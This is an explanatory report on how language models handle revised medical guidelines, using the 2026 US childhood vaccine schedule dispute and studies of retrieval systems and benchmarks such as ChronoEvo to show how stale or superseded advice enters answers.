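Siepmann and colleagues could check GPT-4's hepatitis advice against a single current guideline, but American parents had no single reference for childhood vaccines in 2026. In January the federal government cut the list of vaccines it recommends for every child. The country's paediatricians did not cut theirs, and most states sided with them. In March a court suspended the federal cuts. A model whose knowledge ended in mid-2025 would have been out of date about federal policy in February 2026 and right again by the summer, without any change to the model.

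### From the December vote to the October hearing

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the federal childhood schedule, which lists the vaccines it recommends at each age. Normally a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, votes on changes first. The schedule isn't law, but *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) explains that it influences insurance coverage and which vaccines states require for school.

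In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all 17 members of the panel. In December the new members voted to end the advice, in place since 1991, that every baby get a hepatitis B shot at birth. They recommended delaying the shot for most newborns, but not for those whose mothers had the virus or had not been tested (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further, without consulting the panel. Its new schedule recommended vaccines against only 11 diseases for all children. It recommended the hepatitis B vaccine only for children at high risk, though parents of other children could choose it after talking to a doctor. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule on 26 January, covering 18 diseases. Twelve other national health organisations and 28 states endorsed the Academy's schedule, according to AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains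 Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule*.

The academy and five other medical organisations were already suing Kennedy. On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every vote the new panel had taken. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy called the appointees "distinctly unqualified" and found that Kennedy had not followed a law requiring balanced panels. The preliminary ruling applies while the case continues. The CDC went back to its schedule of 2 July 2025, which includes the routine birth dose, as the Michigan Health & Hospital Association's *CDC Restores Immunization Schedules After Federal Court Order* confirms.

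President Trump responded with two executive orders. The first, on 29 May, called the assessment behind the January schedule a "guiding resource", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. The second, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 10 August 2026), again lists 11 diseases to vaccinate all children against. It did not change the federal schedule, which only the CDC's director can change, after an open meeting of the panel (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026).

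The government appealed only the part of the ruling about the panel's members. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief appeals judge said that Murphy had not explained why blocking the appointees was legally justified. If the government wins, Kennedy's panel could meet again, but the January schedule would stay suspended. The July 2025 schedule was therefore still in force in October, and it remains the federal schedule in December 2026 unless the CDC has acted since. It may have, because the health department can issue new recommendations without violating the court order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) pointed out in April.

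Reliable accounts differ even on how many diseases the federal schedule covered before the cuts. Mosbergen counts 17, while the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) lists 18. The difference is probably meningococcal disease, which is neither on Mosbergen's list of six dropped vaccines nor among the 11 that remained. Mosbergen counts 16 in the restored schedule, because that schedule leaves the decision about COVID-19 shots for healthy children to families and their doctors. A model that gives any of these numbers isn't necessarily out of date.

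### The arguments for and against the cuts

The government's main argument compares the United States with other rich countries. The August order states that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any peer nation, and more than twice as many doses as some European countries. It adds that most peer nations keep vaccination rates high through trust and education instead of mandates, and it presents parental choice as a goal in itself. On hepatitis B, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Begins Process to Align U.S. Core Childhood Vaccine* (2025) describes the birth dose as uncommon in most developed countries, which typically recommend it only for newborns whose mothers test positive.

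Andrew Racine, the academy's president, replied that no new evidence justified significant changes. In a statement quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Trump signs executive order to overhaul pediatric vaccine recommendations*, Racine also cited dozens of studies, covering millions of people, that found no link between vaccines and autism, and said the academy tailors its advice to children living in the United States. Maine CDC, the state health agency, gave a similar reason for staying with the academy, saying it knew of no change in disease trends, vaccine safety or supply that would prompt the cuts. The AAFP, the family doctors' association, noted in August that no medical organisation had endorsed the January schedule.

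The international comparison may well be accurate, but it doesn't settle the question for hepatitis B. A baby infected at birth usually develops a chronic infection, whereas most infected adults clear the virus. Vaccinating only the newborns of infected mothers works if doctors identify nearly all of those mothers in time. Vaccinating every newborn also protects babies whose mothers weren't tested, got a wrong result or caught the virus later in pregnancy. The comparison would be persuasive only if American hospitals identified infected mothers as reliably as hospitals in the countries with targeted policies, which a count of the vaccines on each country's list doesn't measure.

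### "Should my newborn get the hepatitis B vaccine?"

Suppose a parent asks this question, with no search available, to a model whose training data ended in July 2025, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The model would probably answer something like, "Yes. The CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommend a first dose for all newborns." This answer is invented, but more than thirty years of consistent advice make it very likely.

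The answer contains a statement about federal policy and a piece of medical advice. They can go out of date separately.

| When the parent asks | Federal policy at the time | "The CDC recommends it for all newborns" | "Yes, your baby should get it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | All newborns | Correct | Agrees with the CDC and the academy |
| February 2026 | Babies at high risk, others after a talk with a doctor | Stale | Agrees with the academy only |
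| October 2026 | All newborns | Correct | Agrees with the CDC and the academy |

If the July 2025 schedule is in effect in December 2026, neither part of the answer is out of date. But the model would be right by luck, because its training data predates both the change in policy and its reversal. The answer would also leave out the dispute, which may be why the parent asked.

A model with newer training data could do worse. If its data ended in February 2026, it might have learned the January schedule and tell the parent that the CDC no longer recommends the shot for every newborn. By October that answer was out of date, even though it came from more recent documents than the older model's correct answer. A model with a June 2026 cutoff, such as Claude Fable 5.2, could have learned about the March ruling but not the August order, and it might have seen far more text about the cuts than about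 their suspension.

### Reporting a policy and endorsing it

A parent who asks what to do wants advice, but much of a good answer reports what various authorities advise. In February 2026, "The CDC no longer recommends this shot for every newborn" was a true report, and a model could include it without adding "Your newborn doesn't need it," which would have been medical advice that contradicted the academy. The opposite mistake would have been to keep telling parents that the CDC recommended the shot for everyone. Someone convinced that the academy was right might have wanted that answer, but it would have misinformed parents about federal policy.

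Evaluators can check a report against a dated document, but they need to look at the medical evidence to check the advice. A test that marks the whole answer right or wrong combines these two checks into one score.

A model may decline to recommend a schedule because the subject is politically contested and the decision belongs to the parents. It can still report that a dozen national health organisations endorsed the academy's schedule and that none endorsed the CDC's January version. This gives the parent much more information than a list of the positions alone, which would suggest that medical opinion is evenly divided.

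### What a complete answer contains

A complete answer names each authority, its advice, the date and whether the advice still stands.

| Authority | Advice on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, restored schedule | First dose at birth for all | 2 July 2025 | In force again since the March 2026 ruling |
| CDC, January schedule | For babies at high risk, others after a talk with a doctor | 5 January 2026 | Suspended |
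| American Academy of Pediatrics | First dose at birth for all | 26 January 2026 | Current |
| White House | For babies at high risk, others after a talk with a doctor | 10 August 2026 | Does not change the CDC schedule |

A chatbot could explain this in four or five sentences, and could begin by saying that the academy and the schedule in force both recommend the shot at birth.

The answer also depends on where the family lives, which the parent hasn't said. A model could ask or give the main alternatives, as with the factory workers' blood lead. Maine recommends the academy's schedule. In California, clinics could still order every recommended vaccine through the federal programme that supplies free doses, according to the California Department of Public Health's *2026 Child and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (2026). A parent in Europe might live under a policy that offers the birth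 dose only to babies of infected mothers.

The most important missing detail for the baby's health is the mother's test result, because both sides agree that the baby needs the vaccine at birth if she has the virus. An answer that discussed only the court case would leave out this urgent information.

### A test of 13 models that predates the change

*Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, June 2026) contains the largest published set of vaccine questions so far, but it doesn't test the changed schedule. The study put 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines to 13 models in English, Spanish and Chinese. It tested seven of the models in October 2024 and the other six in July 2025, five months before the December vote. The paper doesn't give the date when the questions were collected from health authorities' websites, but the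 answer key almost certainly predates the change.

The models averaged 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese, and 85.3% on the hepatitis B questions. They had evidently learned most of the long-standing advice. The scores can't show how the same models would have answered a parent in February 2026, when some of that advice no longer matched federal policy. If one of the questions was whether the CDC recommends the birth dose for all newborns, a model that answered correctly that month would have been marked wrong under the answer key.

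The researchers also sorted 150 wrong answers from the three best models by type of error. Nearly half were overgeneralisations, which applied a broad rule without the conditions for that vaccine. One of the eight categories was for policies that change over time, but the published table lists only the other seven. Their counts add up to 146, so at most four errors, under 3%, can belong to the missing category. A low number is expected because the answer key and the models' training data come from roughly the same period.

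A test of the changed schedule would need a different kind of answer key. Researchers could ask a model three separate questions: what the CDC recommends, what the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends, and what a parent should do. The correct answer to the first would depend on the date. Comparing the three answers would show whether the model had confused policy with advice.

### Why the newest document can be the wrong one

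The federal schedule in force is the oldest of the four documents in the table of authorities, so the rule "use the newest edition" fails here. It worked for the WHO's hepatitis guideline because the WHO had replaced its own advice. In the table, the newest document is the August executive order, which doesn't change the schedule, and the newest from the CDC is the January schedule, which the court has suspended.

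A better rule is to decide which body's advice the question is about and then find that body's latest guideline that is still in effect. The guideline itself may not show whether it is still in effect. For example, a saved copy of the January schedule wouldn't include a ruling that came ten weeks later.

A page on an official site may also be out of date. CDC's *Child and Adolescent Immunization Schedule by Age* lists a hepatitis B dose at birth, which happens to match the schedule in force, but it must be an older edition because it recommends the 2023–2024 COVID-19 vaccine for all children old enough to have it. A search engine could return this page alongside the suspended schedule and the executive order.

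Finding the schedule in force also doesn't establish whether newborns benefit from the vaccine. In February 2026 the January schedule was in force, but no medical organisation endorsed it. Murphy's ruling didn't answer the question either, because it was based on how Kennedy had chosen the panel and on the CDC's failure to consult it. The answer depends on the medical evidence, which was the same before and after the ruling.

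Sometimes even the federal position is unclear. The court also suspended a June 2025 vote to recommend clesrovimab, a new antibody that protects infants against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections. The July 2025 schedule didn't include clesrovimab, and in April 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether any federal recommendation for it remained. If a parent had asked a model that month whether the CDC recommended clesrovimab, the model should have said that its status was uncertain.

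## Giving models search tools to find the current guideline

A model with a search tool can read a guideline published after its training ended. GPT-4's answers mostly followed the 2024 hepatitis B guideline once Siepmann and colleagues had attached it by hand. A search system has to find the guideline among web pages that still contain the 2015 recommendations, and it may have no reliable way to tell which edition is in force.

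### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a man with hepatitis B tells a chatbot that his viral DNA is 3,000 units per millilitre and his ALT is raised, and asks whether he needs treatment. The 2024 edition of the guideline recommends treating him, but the 2015 edition did not.

The system first has to start a search. Some products search for every question, while in others the model either answers directly or requests a search. The man mentions no date or recent event, so little in his question makes a search request likely. Without a search, the model answers from its training alone, possibly using the 2015 threshold.

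If the model does search, outdated knowledge can affect how it words the query. A query that includes the old threshold of 20,000 units will match pages about the old edition. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) shows how much the wording can matter. It describes a prototype phone app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that searches 87 stored documents offline. When a query described a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the app found a passage that named suitable drugs, and its answer listed them. When the query used "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy, the top results included a student exercise, and the answer recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one.

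Next, the system ranks the documents. Many systems turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and rank the passages by their cosine similarity to the query:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

The score is high when two texts are about the same subject, even if one is no longer valid. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the time limit. The same goes for thresholds of 20,000 and 2,000 units, so the 2015 hepatitis guideline could easily rank first.

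The system then copies the top few passages (three in MAM-AI) into the model's input. The input may contain passages from both editions, and a passage from the middle of a document may not include the year printed on the document's cover. MAM-AI puts a header with the source and page number above each passage, which helps identify the edition if the source's name includes a year.

Finally, the model writes an answer and cites the passages, but a sentence may not agree with the passage it cites. The model could give the 2015 threshold and cite the 2024 guideline, and the man's doctor would discover the mistake only by opening the guideline. A score for the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, so *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) evaluates the search, the choice of evidence and the answer separately.

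### Two search systems and 721 revised recommendations

Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search tools and repeated their test on revised guidelines. They used ToolUniverse, a toolkit that lets a model search PubMed and the web, and Biomni, a general-purpose agent for biomedical research. The table shows how often each combination chose the right advice, first when the question named the newer guideline's year and then when it named the older one's.

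| Model | Search system | Current advice | Older advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The scores without search are higher than the paper's main closed-book results (70.7% for GPT-5), probably because they exclude invalid answers and abstentions. If Guan and colleagues also excluded these when scoring the search systems, each score covers a slightly different set of questions, and a system could score higher by failing to answer the hard ones.

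With 721 questions, a difference of less than about four points in current advice could be due to chance. The only clear change is GPT-5's gain with ToolUniverse, which cut its error rate by a little over a quarter, from 20.3% to 14.7%. GPT-4.1 had the same toolkit and did not improve, which suggests that the benefit depends a lot on how well a model uses its tools.

Search helped GPT-5 more with older advice, perhaps because it had more room to improve there. Even with search, it got almost half of the questions about older advice wrong, which is a poor result for anyone checking an old medical record against the guidelines of its time. Newer models may search better.

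### A failed search, step by step

Guan and colleagues publish the record of one search that ended in a wrong answer. The question was about follow-up for patients who have finished the drug treatment given after surgery for a gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. The right answer was in a 2022 guideline by Spain's medical oncology society and its sarcoma research group.

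| Search | What came back |
|---|---|
| PubMed, guidelines only | Nothing |
| Web | Nine results, with the right guideline first. Others included a separate 2023 guideline by the sarcoma group |
| PubMed Central | A 2024 review article about stomach tumours |
| PubMed record of the right guideline | Title, authors and abstract, with no advice on follow-up |
| Web again | More copies of the right guideline. One preview had part of a sentence on follow-up, jumbled with a reference to a 2016 guideline |
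| The sarcoma group's website | The right guideline, the 2023 one and one from 2017 |

Guan and colleagues blame conflicts between the retrieved documents. They argue that the model had found the right guideline but that the additional web results interfered with it. The search did return several guidelines on the same tumour from different years.

A simpler explanation, which the record also supports, is that the model read too little. The record has no sign that it opened the full guideline. It had the abstract, which only introduces the disease and the guideline, and a few lines of preview text. The full text was free to read, because the benchmark includes only guidelines that PubMed Central holds in full. Discarding more results would have been the right fix if conflicting results caused the error, but it wouldn't have helped if the model read too little. In that case, the system should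 have fetched the whole document.

### Old and new passages in the same input

Some passages in MAM-AI's collection conflict. One WHO document puts the start of active labour at a cervical opening of 4 centimetres, and another at 5. The difference affects when midwives begin charting the progress of labour. Other passages differ on whether a woman who takes emergency contraceptive pills should repeat the dose if she vomits within two hours or within three.

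Ren confirmed 16 such conflicts. They were found during a check of answers that seemed to depart from their sources, so the collection may contain more. In each case the model received both passages, and a grader could mark its answer wrong for contradicting the one it didn't follow.

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, tested on a larger scale how conflicting research affects answers. They took six standard patient questions about each of 1,476 medicines sold in Australia and searched for research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Five models answered using the abstracts most similar to the question, those that contradicted each other most, or those that contradicted each other least. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent. Search systems tend to rank similar abstracts highest.

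A single outdated document can also mislead a model. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents could overturn answers that models got right without retrieval. This happened even when the prompt didn't tell the models to follow the documents, and the effect was worse when it did.

### Why search can make a good model worse

If models tend to follow whatever document they get, search helps only when it finds current advice more often than the model already knows it. Suppose a model gets a share k of questions right without search, the retrieved document gives the current answer for a share r, and the model follows the document a share f of the time. If these are independent, its accuracy with search is

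(1 − f) × k + f × r,

which differs from k by f × (r − k). With r = 75% and f = 90%, a model that already knew 80% of the answers would lose 4.5 points, while one that knew 45% would gain 27. (These figures are invented.)

Vladika and colleagues repeated their test on 512 changed Cochrane conclusions, this time adding the first PubMed result for each question to the prompt. Every model they retested improved, and Qwen 2.5, which had scored lowest, improved most.

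| Model | F1, latest labels, without search | With the first PubMed result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.0 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.2 | 35.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.7 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.1 | 38.8 |

Average recall was still low, between 39% and 44%, when guessing would give 33%. The labels come from the conclusions in the review abstracts, so a model that received the latest abstract every time should have done far better. The first search result was probably often an older version or a different paper. All four versions of the review on children's urinary infections have the same title, so the title doesn't help a search engine find the latest one. Vladika and colleagues don't report how often the first result was the current review.

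In Ren's tests, retrieval did not help even the small model that runs on the phone. Its answers to Kenyan nurses' cases contained 33% of the key facts without retrieval and 28% with it. On another set of health questions, retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for the small model and by 0.10 for a model about eight times as large. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without retrieval, so the passages had less to add and could still make its answers worse.

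### Real sources, wrong answers

In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) tested language models on American neurology guidelines, checking both the answers and their sources. They wrote 130 questions about 13 guidelines and asked every system each question four times. Neurologists rated the answers.

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the guidelines | Llama 3.1 with web search |
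|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 87% | 67% |
| Inaccurate | 28% | 10% | 22% |
| Wrong, including possibly dangerous answers | 12% | 4% | 11% |
| Answers with a fabricated source | 42% | 14% | 0.2% |

Web search almost eliminated invented sources, which appeared in only one of the 520 answers. But the web-search system gave about as many wrong answers as GPT-4o did from memory, and its overall ratings were not significantly better. Readers who judged its answers by whether the links worked would have trusted them too much.

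The comparison is somewhat unfair to web search because the web search system used a different model, and GPT-4o searched a store that held only the guidelines in the test. GPT-4o would probably have scored below 87% if it had searched the whole web. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Masanneck and colleagues also describe outdated advice in answers given with and without retrieval. Without it, a model relied on a 2010 protocol for determining brain death, and one answer required a body temperature of 32°C where the guideline requires 36°C. Retrieval replaced some errors of memory with errors copied from old documents. One system repeated an outdated dosage threshold it had found, and another answer merged contradictory guidelines.

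Both retrieval systems did better on direct questions than on patient cases. GPT-4o with the guidelines got 92% of the direct questions right and 82% of the cases. The researchers suggest that the search is less precise for cases because their wording has less in common with the guideline. This would affect patients most, since they describe symptoms and rarely use a guideline's vocabulary.

GPT-4o alone tended to do worse on newer guidelines, while the web-search system tended to do better. One would hope for this pattern from search, but the researchers warn that it may reflect a bias towards recent pages.

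### Searching before the new guideline exists

Sometimes a search can find new trial evidence but no updated guideline, because the guideline hasn't been revised yet. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* studied this situation with the German-language lymphoma guideline. In August 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and proposed updates to the 2021 edition. Two specialists compared the proposals with the 30 substantive changes in the revision published that October, and gave half credit for partial matches.

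| Area | Changes | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of the disease | 3 | 100% | 67% |
| First treatment | 8 | 44% | 56% |
| Treatment after relapse | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| Special types and situations | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and staging | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Radiotherapy | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 30 | 40% | 37% |

Both models found the important drug trials, including five-year survival results that the revision also used. They missed a change in the role of scans in staging and new evidence on radiation doses, possibly because drug trials and approvals get press releases and news coverage that a web search easily finds, while a paper on radiation doses gets little coverage. News reports made up about a fifth of each model's sources. Gemini cited one of the 26 publications that the committee added to its references, and o4-mini cited three.

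The proposals also contained advice that was wrong for Germany. They presented two drugs approved in the United States and one approved in Japan as the current standard of care. They also replaced an old drug combination with a new one, while the committee listed both as options.

Predicting a committee's decisions is harder than finding a published guideline, and specialists might reasonably disagree with some of those decisions, but that doesn't excuse the factual errors. o4-mini invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from studies 15 times. Of the specific trial results it reported, 16 of 26 were correct, compared with 20 of 23 for Gemini. But when the researchers asked about one named study at a time, the best models got up to 99% of the details right. The difficulty was combining many sources in a long document. Only 5 of the 13 trial results in the second half of o4-mini's draft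 were correct.

### What today's tools show their users

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually let the model decide whether to search, unless the user asks for a search or an administrator has turned search off. Links in an answer show that the assistant searched, but not whether the linked guideline is still in force.

OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, gives sources with every answer, according to its chief executive. It is free for verified health professionals in the United States and Canada, and has licensing deals with Cochrane, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network and several medical publishers. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, compared the tool with UpToDate, an established reference work, by asking both about cervical screening for women aged 18 to 30.

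| | OpenEvidence, April 2026 | OpenEvidence, May 2026 | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date shown | 15 April 2026, when it generated the answer | 13 May 2026, when it generated the answer | 26 March 2026, when editors last updated the topic |
| References | 13 | 23 | 74 |
| From the past two years | 54% | 52% | 22% |
| From American sources | 92% | 83% | 68% |

The date on an OpenEvidence answer is always the day of the search. A doctor could easily take it as a sign that the advice is current, although the search can return a superseded guideline. UpToDate's date is more useful because it shows when someone last revised the topic, though the editors may have missed some changes.

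The answers also assumed the user was American unless the question said otherwise, so a Canadian doctor could get a current guideline meant for another country. The two models made the same mistake with the German lymphoma guideline. Martyniuk and McNeil didn't assess whether the medical advice was correct.

In *Promise or Precaution*, published in October 2026, eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions, stating where they worked. They rated about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. Results for searches from the United States agreed better with management guidelines. The ratings are encouraging, but the clinicians chose common conditions rather than recent changes in advice, so OpenEvidence could still have trouble with revised guidelines.

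Another review of the product, *OpenEvidence*, from January 2026, describes a feature that emails users when there is an update to a question they have asked before. A doctor who looked up a drug before its guideline changed might then hear about the change without asking again.

### Filtering and ranking by date

The simplest remedy is to search only documents from a certain period. A softer one is to lower a document's score as it ages. *NuggetIndex* (2026) gives the usual formula,

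new score = s × e^(−λ × age),

where s is the original similarity and λ sets how fast the score falls. Suppose that in 2026 a search about hepatitis B finds the 2015 guideline, the 2024 guideline and a news article from this year. (The similarity scores are invented.)

| Document | Age in years | Similarity | Score with λ = 0.02 | Score with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 guideline | 11 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
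| 2024 guideline | 2 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| News article | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Without the correction, the 2015 guideline ranks first. With a small λ, the 2024 guideline ranks first, but with a larger λ, the news article does. No single value of λ suits all of medicine, because some guidelines stay in force for a decade and others change within months.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* reports that combining relevance, date and signs that a document has been replaced consistently reduced the harm from outdated documents, provided the dates were reliable. Dates on the web often aren't reliable, since a page updated last week may repeat advice from 2015. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that sorting by date can push relevant documents down the list, and that a model told to prefer recent statements may still choose the wrong one. The newest document also may not be the one in force, as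 with the childhood vaccine schedules.

Discarding weak search results doesn't solve the problem either. Ren tested whether MAM-AI's similarity scores could separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. The strictest cutoff discarded three-quarters of the most useful passages, and most of what it kept still wasn't useful enough. Even accurate relevance scores would not exclude a superseded guideline that is relevant to the question.

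### Marking superseded versions

A more direct approach is to record which document replaces which. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, a system that stores documents with their version history, correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Those documents weren't medical, but the 3,411 guideline histories that Guan and colleagues assembled could provide the same kind of record for medicine.

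*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) applies a related idea to chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence used to recommend graded exercise therapy, a programme of steadily increasing activity, but now advises against it. It also disagrees with a German institute about talking therapy. ARCagent keeps a list of four such disagreements. When a question touches on one of them and the retrieved passages conflict, the system instructs the model to present both sides with their sources.

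| Score | Grok-4.20 alone | With retrieval first | Full ARCagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 91.1% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Conflicts between guidelines | 87.6% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Revision history | 90.6% | 88.5% | 96.8% |
| All questions, human raters | 94.1% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

The full system looks clearly better in the first three rows, where a small language model graded the answers. But three medical graduate students, who didn't know which system had written each answer, rated the full system slightly below the same model without retrieval. The retrieval-first version scored worse than no retrieval under both kinds of grading.

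The list of conflicts is a plain text file that an expert can edit when a guideline changes, which is much quicker than retraining a model. But somebody has to keep it up to date: for the vaccine schedules, an editor would have had to mark the January 2026 version as suspended and the July 2025 version as back in force.

### Restricting the sources

A system can also search only approved sources. Masanneck and colleagues suggest limiting web search to authoritative sites such as the American Academy of Neurology's. *Demo* (2025), which describes a question-answering system for long COVID, reports that a collection of guidelines and systematic reviews gave broader coverage than guidelines alone without adding irrelevant material.

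Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, described in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*. They observe that systems with many tools often cite the first web address they find and skip the official record. Their own system, DrugClaw, searches a fixed set of drug databases and turns to the open web only if those don't provide enough evidence. On 3,772 questions about drugs, it scored 0.918 out of 1 for citing primary sources, about 0.10 more than the next best of the other systems, which included ToolUniverse and Biomni.

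DrugClaw had an advantage because the researchers created the questions by querying the same databases that it searches. The score also measures whether a source is official, not whether it is current. The CDC's outdated schedule page is on an official site, and both of MAM-AI's definitions of active labour come from the WHO, so restricting sources to an approved list would not have excluded any of these documents.

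## When the model has the new guideline but applies it incompletely

A search tool that finds the current guideline helps a patient only if the model then applies it properly. In the hepatitis B study, GPT-4 had the 2024 guideline attached and still lost 3 of the 35 votes on whether its answers agreed with it. That study's five patient cases are too few to show what goes wrong in such answers. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on 1,709 revised recommendations. Its benchmark, ChronoEvo, gives a model an old recommendation and a passage from the new guideline, then asks for the updated advice. The best of the 14 models nearly always picked up the change, but more than a fifth of its answers omitted or misstated an important part of it.

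### From guideline histories to single revisions

ChronoEvo starts from the 3,411 guideline histories that Guan and colleagues assembled. A history can include summaries and parallel publications, which don't replace earlier documents, so GPT-5 checked the pairs and kept only direct revisions. This left 1,266 links between editions. For the 379 links with both full texts available, GPT-5 listed 1,849 changed recommendations and confirmed 1,709 of them in a separate pass. GPT-5 read at most the first 120,000 characters of each document, so a recommendation near the end of a long guideline could wrongly look new or missing.

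GPT-5 also sorted the changes into 12 types.

| Type of change | Revisions | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 541 | The new edition gives advice that the old one lacked |
| Diagnosis | 177 | Criteria or tests |
| Procedure | 164 | When or how to carry out a procedure |
| Dose or schedule | 152 | Amount, frequency, duration or timing |
| Strength or certainty | 149 | How firmly the panel recommends something, or how sure it is of the evidence |
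| Threshold | 116 | The cut-off for a decision |
| Wider population | 104 | The advice covers more patients |
| Monitoring | 76 | Follow-up |
| Removal | 75 | The advice is gone, with nothing in its place |
| Replacement | 73 | Different advice on the same matter |
| Narrower population | 65 | The advice covers fewer patients |
| Other | 17 | – |

Additions make up almost a third of the set, whereas Guan and colleagues excluded advice on matters that the older edition didn't cover.

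### Three conditions, one set of results

Zeng and colleagues asked the model for the current recommendation under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model got only the clinical topic. In the "prior-only" condition, it also got the old recommendation and its year. In the "full-evidence" condition, it got the old recommendation, a supporting passage from the new guideline, the years of both, and an instruction to update the advice.

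The paper reports scores only for the full-evidence condition. It therefore doesn't show how much the new passage helped, or how often a model would have known the new advice anyway. The closest it comes is a measure called revision gain,

G = F1(answer, new recommendation) − F1(old recommendation, new recommendation),

where F1 measures how many words two texts share. G is positive when the answer is closer in wording to the new recommendation than the old recommendation is. This was so for 90.2% of the revisions with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that the researchers studied in most detail. But the comparison is with repeating the old advice word for word, not with what the model would have written without the passage.

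Word overlap is also a poor measure of meaning. Suppose the old text is "treat above 20,000 units" and the new one is "treat above 2,000 units". They share three of their four words, so their F1 is 0.75. The answer "Patients whose viral DNA exceeds 2,000 units per millilitre should start antiviral drugs" is right, but it shares only two words with the new text. Its F1 is 2 × 2 / (13 + 4) ≈ 0.24, which makes G about −0.51. An answer that copied the old text, with its outdated threshold, would score higher.

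### Recognised, correct and complete

For this reason the main results rely on GPT-5 as a judge. It received the old recommendation, the passage, the new recommendation and the model's answer, and decided among other things:

- whether the answer reflected the direction or meaning of the change (recognition);
- whether it was consistent with the new recommendation (clinical correctness);
- whether it faithfully included every clinically important part of the change (full incorporation, or completeness).

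The ChronoEvo paper has no worked example, so the Spanish rectal cancer guideline from Guan and colleagues' data is used here to show the difference. The 2021 edition reserved monitoring without surgery for trials and selected patients. Under the 2025 edition, doctors should present it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response (no detectable tumour), because its outcomes are comparable to surgery's. The answers and ratings below are invented.

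| Answer | Recognised | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate. Monitoring is only for trials and selected patients. | No | No | No |
| Monitoring is now an accepted alternative to surgery after drug treatment and radiation. | Yes | No | No |
| If no tumour is detectable, monitoring is a reasonable option. | Yes | Yes | No |
| If thorough tests find no remaining tumour, present monitoring as an option, because outcomes are comparable to surgery. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

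The second answer is the dangerous one because it sounds up to date but omits the condition that the tumour must be gone, so a patient with remaining cancer might go without an operation. The third answer leaves out that the response must be well documented and that doctors should raise the option themselves. It is debatable whether this makes the answer incomplete, and a lenient judge might well have passed it.

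### Better models, and a gap that remains

| Model | Recognised | Correct | Complete | Recognised minus complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced as its flagship model in June 2026 (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), had the highest scores of the 14 models. Larger models generally did better on all three measures, and OpenAI's three models had smaller gaps than most of the open models. Within a single family, however, larger models didn't have significantly smaller gaps. Models with extra medical training also had large gaps.

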